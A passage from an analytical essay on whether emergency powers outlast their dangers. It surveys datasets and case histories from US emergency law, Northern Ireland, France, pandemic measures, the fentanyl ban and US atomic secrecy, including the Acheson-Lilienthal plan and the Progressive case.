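The pattern for democracies and autocracies reversed during the pandemic. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies in 2020 and 2021 were substantially more likely among democracies. Unlawful behaviour was also more likely in countries with better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions. The result for rule of law may partly reflect detection, since independent courts and journalists expose violations that would go unrecorded elsewhere. Alternatively, democratic governments in a hurry may have skipped procedures that autocrats' constitutions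 never imposed. Either way, some governments with good records in ordinary times broke their own emergency rules during the pandemic.

### Covid-19 and the return to normal

The pandemic put unusually many countries under emergency rule at the same time. Bjørnskov and Voigt count 99 in a constitutional state of emergency at the start of May 2020, and several more in an undeclared one. They also found that governments used executive decrees as a substitute for declaring emergencies. This makes comparisons between countries with and without a declared emergency less reliable, because some of the countries without one were using similar powers.

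In April 2020, V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* (Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz, 2020) tried to identify early which democracies were in danger. It rated governments' responses to the pandemic on nine indicators, such as restrictions on the media, discrimination, limits on the legislature and the lack of an end date. One severe violation was enough to put a country at high risk. It also moved a country up one risk level if its democracy had declined substantially over the previous ten years, as had happened in 26 countries, including the United States and Poland. It placed 48 countries at high risk, 34 at medium and 47 at low.

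These ratings were forecasts, made within weeks of the first lockdowns. They also cannot show whether emergencies cause democratic decline or decline leads to emergencies, because the ratings already factored in earlier decline. A year later, V-Dem reported that the pandemic's direct effects on levels of democracy had been limited so far, but warned that the long-term consequences could be worse. The largest wave of emergencies on record therefore did not quickly lead to democratic collapse on a similar scale.

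Higgs's ratchet predicts that countries will not fully recover what they lose in an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024), in *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?*, tested a similar claim across 850 emergencies by measuring how long countries took to regain their earlier institutional quality and civil liberties. A fair share recovered very rapidly, but others recovered very slowly and may in practice never have done so. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during the emergency.

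This finding counts against a universal ratchet, but it supports the narrower worry that larger powers are harder to take back. As usual in such comparisons, countries that grant large powers may differ in other ways. The study also measures the recovery of rights, which may come long before or after the emergency legally ends.

Researchers have given less attention to the legal length of emergencies. By 2017, only about 36% of the constitutions surveyed set a fixed period and required legislative approval for any extension. *EmPower Data* (Stewart, 2024) records emergency and martial law declarations from 1995 to 2022 and, where possible, the places they applied to. Researchers could use it to separate a local flood order from a national crackdown, which would make Peltz's comparison fairer.

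### Dangers and controls outside the datasets

Lührmann and Rooney write that states of emergency exist to combat "existential threats", and Peltz uses the same phrase. They use "existential" roughly as the Copenhagen School does, so it covers a coup attempt or an insurgency. None of these datasets separates dangers to humanity from other threats. The justifications that Bjørnskov and Voigt found in constitutions include internal security and "general danger". A government worried about an engineered virus or an AI system would have to justify an emergency on one of those grounds.

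It is unclear whether an emergency declared over a dangerous technology would turn out more like one declared over a flood or one declared over a coup. As in political turmoil, the danger would be man-made, and officials would have to decide which people were dangerous. But those people might be the staff of a few laboratories, whom the government could restrain without restricting the opposition or the press.

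Bjørnskov and Voigt's index also leaves out controls on technology. They deliberately exclude ordinary statutes, because a government can change a statute too easily for it to be a real constraint, but countries usually control dangerous technology by statute. The United States, for example, gets no points in the index for its law on nuclear secrecy.

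## Case histories: emergency laws that lasted, and some that ended

The histories of individual emergencies can show what officials did with a power after the danger that prompted it had passed, which averages across countries cannot. The fullest record is American, because a Senate committee that set out in the 1970s to end one forgotten emergency found four still in effect.

### From the First World War to 1973

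Between 1916 and the end of 1917, Congress passed 22 statutes that let President Wilson take control of private property for the war, according to Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. One was the Trading with the Enemy Act, which mostly covered dealings with Germany and its allies, but section 5(b) let the president regulate gold exports and transfers of credit to any foreign country. After the armistice, Wilson gave up his wartime authority and asked Congress to repeal the emergency statutes. The Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency's *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973) records that Congress kept only the Trading with the Enemy Act and a food-control measure.

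When Franklin Roosevelt used section 5(b) to close the banks in March 1933, the country was not at war, and the section exempted credit transactions wholly within the United States. Three days later Congress approved the closure and extended the section to any national emergency a president declared. The House debated the bill for 38 minutes, with one copy on the floor. Banks began to reopen the following week, but the emergency declaration had no end date and stayed in force.

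In 1971 Senator Charles Mathias proposed a study of how to end the emergency that President Truman had declared during the Korean War, the only one that he and his colleagues knew about. According to the final report of the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), the study found that Roosevelt's emergency was also still in force, as were two declared by President Nixon, one over an eight-day postal strike in March 1970 and the other over trade and currency in August 1971.

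Nobody in the government had a complete list of the powers these declarations made available. The committee's staff searched the Air Force's computer-tape copy of the US Code for words such as "invasion" and "national emergency", and listed 470 provisions. Some let the president seize property, restrict travel or take over transport. The staff also found that a law the government had used to intern Japanese Americans was still on the books, although Congress had meant it only for the Second World War.

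Most of these powers went unused, but presidents used a few for new purposes. Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon did so without having to persuade Congress that a new emergency existed. In 1968 Johnson used emergency powers to control American investment abroad because of a balance-of-payments problem, and in 1971 Nixon used them to suspend a law on construction workers' wages.

Congress had given presidents their emergency powers, usually during a crisis and in bills that the executive branch had drafted, and the committee did not accuse presidents of seizing them. The drafters had little reason to propose an end date, and hardly anyone in Congress expected a temporary emergency to last forty years. The emergency declarations continued by default because nobody had to renew them.

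The committee also blamed the atmosphere of the Cold War for prolonging Truman's emergency. His proclamation came the closest of the four to claiming an existential danger, since it warned of "world conquest by communist imperialism". But Truman said that Americans might lose their freedoms, not that humanity might die out. Other emergencies did end, including Wilson's and, in 1952, the ones that Roosevelt had declared in 1939 and 1941.

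### The reform and what followed

Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended, with two years' notice, the powers that depended on the four old emergency declarations, but exempted section 5(b). Little, writing for History.com, says that the Act ended the emergencies themselves, which is nearly right, and that it required presidents to renew new ones every year. In 1977 Congress confined section 5(b) to wartime but let existing uses continue if the president renewed them each year. The embargo on Cuba, imposed in the 1960s, was one of those uses, so it continued under a law written for war with Germany.

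For new peacetime emergencies Congress passed IEEPA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It works in four steps.

1. The president identifies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security, foreign policy or the economy. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains, the threat must come wholly or substantially from outside the United States.
2. The president declares a national emergency over that threat under the 1976 Act.
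3. Officials may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. They can freeze a bank account, for example, or ban an import.
4. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it.

The last step is a weaker limit than it looks, because a notice takes a few paragraphs and needs nobody else's consent. Casey and colleagues report that some experts consider the renewals a formality.

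As a second check, the U.S. Congress had required each house to consider, every six months, a vote on ending an emergency. The two houses could end it by a concurrent resolution, which the president does not sign. In 1983 the Supreme Court held in an unrelated immigration case that Congress could not override the executive in this way. Congress then switched to a joint resolution, which a president can veto, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in both houses instead of a simple majority. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

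President Carter was the first to use IEEPA. He declared an emergency in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and froze the Iranian government's property. The hostages came home in January 1981. Every president since has renewed the emergency, explaining in the renewal notices that relations with Iran are not yet normal and that the two countries are still carrying out the agreements that freed the hostages.

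Part of the reason is administrative. Sanctions imposed under IEEPA lose their legal basis when the emergency ends, so a president who wants to keep them must keep the emergency. American export controls depended on emergency declarations for years for a similar reason. Congress has reinforced this dependence by repeatedly telling presidents to impose sanctions under IEEPA. Iran's government may well remain dangerous, but it is not an emergency in the ordinary sense of a sudden event that leaves no time for legislation.

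Casey and colleagues counted 77 emergencies that had invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) by September 2025, of which 46 were still in force. They say these emergencies often last nearly a decade. The targets have widened from foreign governments to include terrorists, hackers and people connected with the International Criminal Court.

Presidents have ended some national emergencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations under the National Emergencies Act, Part 1* (2019) lists emergencies over Burundi and Zimbabwe, which President Biden later ended in 2021 and 2024. But on the day he ended the Zimbabwe emergency, the Treasury sanctioned the country's president under a different one, which covers human rights abuse and corruption worldwide.

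The same list includes an emergency declared in 1994 over the proliferation of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It is the closest on the list to an emergency about existential risk, and presidents have renewed it repeatedly without much public notice. Its main tools are sanctions and trade restrictions on foreigners. The danger continues, and it is hard to say what event would allow a president to end the emergency.

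### Tariffs under IEEPA

In 2025 President Trump put IEEPA to a new use by imposing tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145% for a time. He justified the tariffs by declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and over trade deficits that he called "large and persistent", although the law requires the threat to be unusual. Other statutes allow the president to impose tariffs but limit them, in one case to 15% for 150 days. The government claimed that IEEPA set no limit on their size or duration.

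The US Supreme Court rejected that claim by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports, but it never mentions tariffs or duties, and the majority refused to read a power to tax into such a general word. No earlier president had claimed that power under IEEPA in almost fifty years. Chief Justice Roberts also noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect, including the one over Iran, and repeated a warning from a 1952 case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

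The ruling shows that a court can stop a new use of an old power, even one central to a president's economic policy. But the Court did not decide whether trade deficits are an emergency, and it ended none of the emergency declarations. According to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, Trump dropped his tariffs on countries that supply Cuba with oil but kept the emergency he had declared to impose them.

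### Northern Ireland and Britain

The parliament of Northern Ireland passed its Special Powers Act in April 1922, during fighting that had killed hundreds of people in two years. The Act, which was meant to last one year, let the home affairs minister take whatever steps he thought necessary to keep the peace. Officials used it to intern people without trial.

The violence fell sharply within months, but the parliament renewed the Act every year until 1928, then extended it for five years, and made it permanent in 1933. This is a fairly clear case of a power outlasting its original rationale, since the province was much calmer when legislators removed the time limit than it had been in 1922. Renewal was easy because the same unionist party always had a majority, and the people most exposed to the powers, Irish nationalists, were always in the minority. Ministers also came to use the Act for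 more routine purposes, such as banning republican newspapers, processions and commemorations of the 1916 Easter Rising.

The Act's defenders could say the danger had only subsided. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) attacked again in the 1950s, and serious violence returned from 1969. But when the government used the Act to intern hundreds of suspects in August 1971, the killing increased. The British parliament replaced the Act in 1973 with another emergency law that kept many of the same powers.

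Britain passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people on 21 November 1974. It banned the IRA, allowed the police to hold suspects for up to seven days without charge, and let ministers exclude people from Great Britain. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, called the powers draconian and promised that they would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

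Parliament renewed the powers, and passed new versions of the Act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. Members could not amend a renewal order, so anyone who opposed one power had to vote against all of them and risk looking soft on terrorism. The Labour party voted against renewal for years without success. By the early 1990s the police had detained about 7,000 people under the Act in connection with Northern Ireland, and by the criminologist Paddy Hillyard's count they released more than four-fifths without charge. Jenkins wrote in his memoirs that he did not regret the law but would have been horrified to learn in 1974 that it would still exist nearly two decades later.

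Still, the IRA kept bombing English cities until 1996, so for most of those years Parliament was responding to a continuing danger. The evidence of a ratchet is stronger after the IRA stopped its campaign in 1997. The Good Friday Agreement followed in 1998, but Parliament then passed the Terrorism Act 2000, which was permanent and covered terrorism of every kind. Ministers argued that international terrorism was a growing threat, and the attacks of September 2001 soon made that argument look stronger. The change also fits the earlier pattern of legislatures keeping emergency powers and giving a new reason for them.

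### France after November 2015

Gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015. President Hollande declared a state of emergency that night under a 1955 law written for the war in Algeria. The law let officials search homes and confine people to their houses without a judge's approval. The government could declare a state of emergency for only twelve days, and parliament had to approve any extension.

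Parliament extended France's state of emergency six times, and it lasted almost two years. By January 2016 Jean-Jacques Urvoas, who led the parliamentary committee monitoring the emergency, thought most of its benefit had passed because the searches had lost the element of surprise. On 14 July 2016 President Hollande announced that he would let it end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency within days. The attack happened while the emergency powers were in force, so one could also have taken it as evidence that they did not work, but no politician wanted to be responsible for letting them lapse the week after.

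Officials also used the powers against people who had nothing to do with the attacks. They confined about two dozen environmental activists to their homes during the 2015 Paris climate conference. Amnesty International counted 639 orders issued up to May 2017 that barred named individuals from demonstrations, of which 574 concerned protests against a new labour law.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Macron signed a law that made weaker versions of several emergency powers part of ordinary law. Officials can order someone to stay within a town, rather than a house, and they now need a judge's permission to search a home. Parliament set the main powers to expire at the end of 2020, postponed the expiry, and made them permanent in July 2021. The danger persisted, though attacks on the scale of 2015 did not recur in those years.

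*COVID-19, Counter-Terrorism and Emergency Law*, a report Ní Aoláin wrote as a United Nations special rapporteur, says that counter-terrorism laws have become a "de facto permanent emergency" in several countries. She argues that vague definitions of terrorism make this easier because governments can apply them to dissenters and minorities. She found that some governments then used their counter-terrorism agencies and powers to deal with Covid-19.

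### Section 215 of the Patriot Act

Congress gave some parts of the Patriot Act an expiry date, including section 215, which let the FBI ask a secret court for an order to obtain "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation, such as business records. Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it repeatedly, sometimes for only a few months.

For much of that time, secrecy kept most members of Congress from knowing what they were renewing, so the votes forced by the expiry date were nearly useless as a review. The government had persuaded the secret court that the records of nearly all American telephone calls were relevant, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting them in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed this in June 2013. A federal oversight board then reported that it had found no counter-terrorism investigation in which the programme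 had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

After the disclosure, the expiry date mattered more. In June 2015 Congress let the section lapse for a day, then restored it without bulk collection. In 2019 the NSA closed the smaller programme that had replaced bulk collection, after it proved expensive and error-prone and produced very little. The section lapsed again in March 2020. The House and Senate disagreed about the terms of renewal, and Trump, angry about FBI surveillance of a former campaign adviser, threatened a veto.

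Section 215 ended because the agencies had little use left for its most controversial programme and because the House, the Senate and the president all had to agree to renew it. Nobody had declared the danger of terrorism over. The FBI could still use Section 215 in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

### Censorship and Covid-19

Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship in December 1941, less than two weeks after Pearl Harbor. At its peak it employed more than 14,000 people, who opened international mail and read cables. Newspapers and radio stations followed a voluntary code about what not to report. The office's director, Byron Price, closed it on 15 August 1945, within a day of Truman's announcement that Japan had surrendered.

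Several things made this easy. The war had a clear end date, and the people the office restrained owned newspapers and could complain loudly. Price had been an editor at the Associated Press and wanted to go back to a free press. No other agency depended on the censors for its own work. The government did keep atomic energy secret after the office closed.

In a more recent case, Michigan's Covid-19 emergency powers ended while infections were rising. When the legislature refused to extend the emergency in April 2020, Governor Gretchen Whitmer relied on a 1945 law that let her continue it indefinitely. The state's supreme court struck down that law in October, but within days the state health department had reissued many of the restrictions under a public health statute.

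In Pennsylvania the legislature voted in June 2020 to end the governor's emergency, but the state's supreme court held that he could veto the resolution. Congress had faced the same obstacle since 1983. Pennsylvania voters removed it in May 2021 by amending the state constitution to let legislators end a declaration without the governor's signature. They also limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature approved an extension. Legislators ended the Covid-19 emergency the following month. The Cato Institute, which wants similar limits in place before any emergency involving AI, adds that Kentucky and Ohio also restricted their governors, but complains that all these reforms came only after governors had used the powers.

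The national emergency over Covid-19 ended in April 2023, when President Biden signed a joint resolution from Congress. He had opposed the resolution, but he had already planned to end the emergency a month later. Ní Aoláin acknowledges that some countries discarded or revised their pandemic powers as the disease changed.

### A ban that became permanent while the danger continued

In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration used an emergency power to ban all "fentanyl-related substances" for two years. Fentanyl is a very strong opioid, and chemists could make slightly different versions faster than officials could ban them one at a time. The order therefore covered a whole family of molecules, including many nobody had yet made. Of these cases, the order comes closest to suppressing a technology.

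Congress repeatedly extended the ban, then made it permanent in July 2025 with large majorities in both houses. Synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl, killed about 31,000 Americans in 2018 and more than 70,000 in 2022. Deaths had fallen to around 48,000 by 2024, still well above the level when the ban began. The extensions look like a textbook ratchet, but given these deaths, Posner and Vermeule would say that the emergency had revealed a gap in the law and that Congress had sensibly filled it.

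There are reasonable objections to the ban. Most of those deaths involved fentanyl itself, which was already strictly controlled, and some scientists complained that banning a whole family of substances would hinder research into treatments, including possible antidotes. In response, the permanent law made some research easier. These objections concern whether the ban works and what harm it does. They applied just as much in 2018, so they do not show that the ban outlasted its purpose.

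### Comparing the cases

| Power | Trigger | Promised duration | Actual duration | How it ended | Did the danger persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading with the Enemy Act, 1917 | War with Germany | None stated | More than a century | Congress confined it to wartime in 1977 but allowed existing uses to continue | No, the war ended in 1918 |
| US banking emergency, 1933 | Bank runs | None stated | 45 years | Congress ended its powers in a general reform | No, the panic soon passed |
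| US postal emergency, 1970 | Postal strike | None stated | 8 years | The same reform | No, the strike lasted eight days |
| US emergency over Iran, 1979 | Seizure of hostages | One year, renewable | More than 45 years | It has not ended | The hostages came home in 1981, but hostility continued |
| Northern Ireland Special Powers Act, 1922 | Civil violence | One year | 51 years | The British parliament replaced it with another emergency law | It faded in the 1920s and later returned |
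| Prevention of Terrorism Act, 1974 | Birmingham bombings | Six months | 26 years | A permanent law replaced it | Yes, until the late 1990s |
| French state of emergency, 2015 | Paris attacks | Twelve days | Nearly two years | It expired as parliament moved weaker powers into ordinary law | Yes |
| Section 215, 2001 | September 2001 attacks | Four years | 18 years | Congress and the president failed to agree on renewal | Yes, at a lower level |
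| US Office of Censorship, 1941 | Entry into the Second World War | The length of the war | Under four years | Its director closed it | No |
| Michigan Covid-19 emergency, 2020 | Pandemic | No limit under the 1945 law | Seven months | A court struck down the law | Yes |
| Pennsylvania Covid-19 emergency, 2020 | Pandemic | 90 days, renewable | 15 months | Voters changed the rules and legislators ended it | Yes |
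| US ban on fentanyl-related substances, 2018 | Overdose deaths | Two years | Permanent since 2025 | It has not ended | Yes |

The powers that most clearly outlived their dangers were those of the banking and postal emergencies, which continued without anyone having to act. Where someone did have to renew a power, the danger had usually survived in some form, and critics and defenders can both find support in the record. Annual renewal by the president alone has been a weak check on the Iran emergency. Requiring a legislature to renew powers did little in Northern Ireland, where one party always won, but it eventually ended section 215.

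A power's duration is also a poor guide to the harm it did. The postal emergency restricted hardly anyone after the strike, while the French emergency, which lasted less than two years, did more harm to ordinary protesters.

### Why famous cases mislead

People know about the Special Powers Act and the emergency of 1933 because they lasted. A critic who collects well-known examples will therefore find mostly emergency powers that persisted, even if nearly all emergencies end promptly. The episodes that Higgs chose have the same selection bias.

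Even a complete list of the emergencies in force today has the same bias. If a country declares ten one-year emergencies and one thirty-year emergency every year, then after a few decades about ten short emergencies and thirty long ones will be in force at any moment. The long ones will make up three-quarters of the list, but only one in eleven of the emergencies declared.

Short emergencies can also drop out of the record. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2019), a running list of American declarations, at first omitted President Bush's 2005 declaration after Hurricane Katrina because that declaration did not cite the 1976 Act. Bush had used it to suspend the wage law that Nixon suspended in 1971, and he revoked the declaration within two months.

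Adding a few cases that ended does not correct the bias, because people choose those cases for having ended. The histories can show how a power survives, but estimating how often powers survive requires following every declaration from its first day. The IEEPA emergencies come closest to such a sample, and 31 of the 77 had ended by September 2025. But several of the other 46 were less than a year old, and IEEPA mostly covers sanctions on foreigners, who cannot vote against the president who renews the sanctions.

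## Case history: atomic secrecy in the United States since 1945

Wartime censorship of the press and the post ended in August 1945, but the army still kept the atomic bomb secret. A year later Congress replaced the army's rules with a permanent law. That law has governed nuclear information for eighty years, which is the longest record of how a state handles a technology that many people think could end civilisation.

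In *Restricted Data* (2021), the historian Alex Wellerstein traces atomic secrecy to scientists, starting in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked other physicists to stop publishing on the chain reaction. A group in Paris refused, but by 1940 American physicists were voluntarily holding back papers on fission. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the lack of publications, which suggested secret research, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

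### The scientists' campaign

After Hiroshima, many of the same scientists used fear to argue for international control. In January 1946 the chemist Harold Urey told readers of *Collier's*, "I write this to frighten you." That March the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the bomb project had just founded, published *One World or None*, a short book of essays by Einstein, Oppenheimer, Szilard and others. It sold about 100,000 copies. In one essay Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to Manhattan.

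The scientists argued that other countries would soon learn to make the bomb, because the laws of physics are the same everywhere, and that no defence against it was likely. They concluded that only world control could prevent a ruinous war. Their warnings were mostly about burned cities and the collapse of civilisation, since the bombs of 1946 could not have killed everyone.

The historian Paul Boyer argued in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the campaign backfired, because frightened Americans came to want more bombs than the Russians had. That is hard to prove, since the Cold War would have hardened opinion anyway, but it fits Sears's theory that fear of a rival tends to outweigh fear of a common danger.

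### The plan for international control

The American government took up the idea. A committee under Dean Acheson, appointed on 7 January 1946, relied on a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal and guided by Oppenheimer. It produced the Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The report's first principle, quoted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, was that nations must not be left to carry on "intrinsically dangerous activities" for themselves.

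An international Atomic Development Authority would carry out the dangerous work instead of individual countries. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world and keep surveying for new ones. It would also run the plants that turned these materials into bomb fuel, and no country could make bombs. Countries could still do safer work under licence, such as using radioactive isotopes in medicine or running small research reactors.

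The consultants preferred ownership to inspection alone because it made cheating easier to recognise. If every country could run large reactors but promised not to make bombs, an inspector who found a reactor would have to work out what its owner intended. If only the agency could own large reactors, any national one would be a violation. The agency would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized the plants on its own soil would alert the others without gaining a decisive lead.

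This would have been suppression on an enormous scale, but it would not have required watching ordinary people. Bomb fuel comes from rare ores and large factories, so inspectors would mainly have had to watch those. Bostrom's "easy nukes" are frightening because making them would require neither.

One part of the plan, the hope that power stations could run on "denatured" fuel, was weaker than it looked. This fuel contained an added isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb. Readers asked how much safety that gave, and in April General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, gathered some of its leading scientists to answer, according to a press release in the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Outsiders could not check the answer because the relevant physics was secret. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with a kind of plutonium that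 denaturing was meant to make unsuitable for weapons.

### Why the plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, once the control system was working.

Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union on 19 June, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. He proposed that governments ban the bomb first, destroy all stocks within three months, and agree on controls afterwards. Each proposal put the risk on the other side. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have required the Americans to destroy theirs before anyone could check whether the Soviets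 were building any.

In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed Soviet consent in the Security Council, and the talks continued until the Soviet Union vetoed it in 1948. Baruch's demand about the veto made agreement harder, and so did the two bombs that the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. But Stalin was already racing to build a bomb and was unlikely to let foreign inspectors move freely around the country, so the gentler version of the plan would probably have failed too.

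This is the closest governments have come to creating the kind of world authority Thiel fears. It had a president's support and an unusually frightening argument behind it, but the two most important governments did not trust each other enough to create it.

### Secret from birth

Congress wrote a national law while the diplomats talked. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 included a section headed "Dissemination of Information". After news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, a Senate committee rewrote the section as "Control of Information". Fear of Soviet spies shaped the secrecy clause more than fear of the end of civilisation did. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. It made the government the sole owner of bomb fuel and put the programme under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

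The Act also created Restricted Data, a category separate from ordinary classification that makes nuclear information secret from the moment it exists. The definition has changed little since 1946. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of bomb fuel, and the use of that fuel to produce energy, except data that officials have removed from the category.

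| | Ordinary classified information | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A president's executive order | An act of Congress |
| When it becomes secret | When an official decides to classify it | When it comes into existence |
| Whose information | The government's | Anyone's |
| How the secrecy ends | Often on a set date, usually within 25 years | Only when officials decide to release it |

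The Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data to anyone with the intention of harming the United States or helping a foreign country, or with reason to believe that the disclosure will do either. The prohibition applies to a physicist who has never worked for the government as well as to a weapons designer. The maximum penalty was death until 1969.

The present rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), are milder than the phrase "secret from birth" suggests. New information that fits the definition counts as secret until the Department of Energy's director of classification rules on it. The director must consider whether knowledgeable people already know it, whether it would help a foreign government or a terrorist, and whether publication would benefit public debate or the economy. If the need for secrecy is in significant doubt,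 the director cannot classify it. Basic science and most information on civilian reactors are presumed open, while detailed bomb designs are presumed secret, even for weapons retired decades ago.

Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can decide to classify privately produced information. The decision must be in writing, and the department must then publish a notice, which can leave out all the details. In 2001 the department classified an Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers this way. The Act seems to make a private inventor's idea secret as soon as it exists, while the regulation seems to require an order first. No court has decided whether Congress can make a private idea secret from the moment it is created.

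Officials review their classification guides at least every five years, and anyone may propose information for release. Releasing information on the military use of nuclear weapons also requires the Pentagon's agreement. Leaking information does not declassify it, and people with clearances are not allowed to confirm that a leaked document is accurate. "Formerly Restricted Data", despite its name, is still secret.

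The government has sometimes reduced the amount of nuclear information it keeps secret. In December 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, disclosed 204 previously unannounced nuclear tests. Five years later Congress, worried that officials had released weapons data by mistake, ordered a new check of records that other agencies were opening to the public.

### The rule in 2026

The United States still uses the Restricted Data classification. In June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, announced a cloud computing system for Restricted Data, built with Amazon (NNSA, 2026).

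A month earlier, the Department of Energy's *Zero Based Regulating* (2026) had proposed that many of the department's regulations lapse unless the secretary extended them. Most would last a year, but those on Restricted Data would last five, and the secretary could extend them repeatedly. The department first tried to adopt the change without the usual process. It withdrew that version on 9 July after critical comments, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), but it could still adopt the proposal.

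This would put an expiry date on the regulation, much like the sunset clauses that critics of emergency powers usually ask for, but the secrecy comes from the Act, which has no expiry date. The regulation contains the five-year reviews, the rule about significant doubt, and a ban on using classification to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. If it lapsed without a replacement, many of the limits on secrecy would disappear while the secrecy itself remained.

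### Secret inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers much more than nuclear weapons. The patent office screens applications and shows the sensitive ones to defence agencies. If the head of an agency thinks disclosure would harm national security, the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* explains that the mildest orders only restrict exports, while the strictest forbid all disclosure, and that they can apply to inventions that private individuals developed with their own money. Inventors can claim compensation, and two who sued the Air Force settled for $63,000 in 2015.

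At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to patent office figures in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Two unofficial sources, bikepaths.vercel.app's *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024) and the video *Your patent sucks*, put the total a year later at 6,543. The first also reports 102 new orders and 30 withdrawn ones over that year, which accounts exactly for the rise from the official 2024 figure. The office received about 475,000 applications in the same year, according to Squires (2026), so roughly one in 4,700 led to a new order.

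Secrecy orders on patent applications are rare, but they seldom end. Around 6,000 were in force in September 2024. The Patent Office had withdrawn 81 in the previous five years, or about one in 400 each year. Agencies are supposed to renew each order annually, but the law suspends that requirement during a national emergency. Truman's emergency of 1950 therefore kept the orders in force without annual renewal until 1979.

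Secrecy orders have also ended in large numbers. The patent office withdrew more than 6,500 wartime orders in 1945, although the total had risen again to nearly 2,400 by 1951. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2013), it was 5,540 in 1994 and 5,445 in 2013, before the recent rise.

Existential danger explains few of the secrecy orders on inventions. The Department of Energy requested only 23 of the 674 new orders in the five years to 2024, and the Navy and the Air Force requested most of the rest. Most secrecy orders concern inventions developed with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016), so most of the people affected had some reason to expect secrecy. The agencies do not publish their current criteria (Federation of American Scientists, 2018), so it is hard to say whether the orders are justified.

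### *United States v. The Progressive*

In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission made *Scientific American* burn 3,000 copies of an issue that contained an article about the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. In 1979 a court case tested the government's power to stop such publications.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former air force pilot, wanted to show that nuclear secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about the arms race. He toured weapons factories, interviewed scientists, read encyclopaedias and other public sources, and worked out how a fission bomb sets off a much larger fusion explosion. *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. A draft reached the Department of Energy, which said the article contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. When the magazine refused, the government went to court.

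The government said the article would help other countries build hydrogen bombs sooner. Judge Robert Warren thought it might let a medium-sized nation move faster, though he accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide and that a country would still need a large industrial effort. He wrote that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its freedom, while a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He issued a temporary order on 9 March 1979 and an injunction later that month.

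Few official documents show the argument from extinction as plainly as Warren's court order. He compared the worst outcome on each side and gave little weight to how unlikely annihilation was, or to how much one article could change that likelihood. This reasoning, an example of the fanaticism problem, would let the government win almost any case about a nuclear secret.

For the trial, the magazine's lawyers obtained clearances that let them read the government's secret evidence, but they could not discuss it with the editors, who had refused clearances. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found weapons reports with similar information on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, where the first bombs were designed. Officials had declassified the reports by mistake.

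Then Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected documents on nuclear weapons, described much the same ideas in a letter to a senator. A Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

The case shows that the government could not keep a physical principle secret once outsiders went looking for it, and that its lawsuit encouraged more of them to look. The injunction delayed the magazine's publication by about six months, and nobody was prosecuted.

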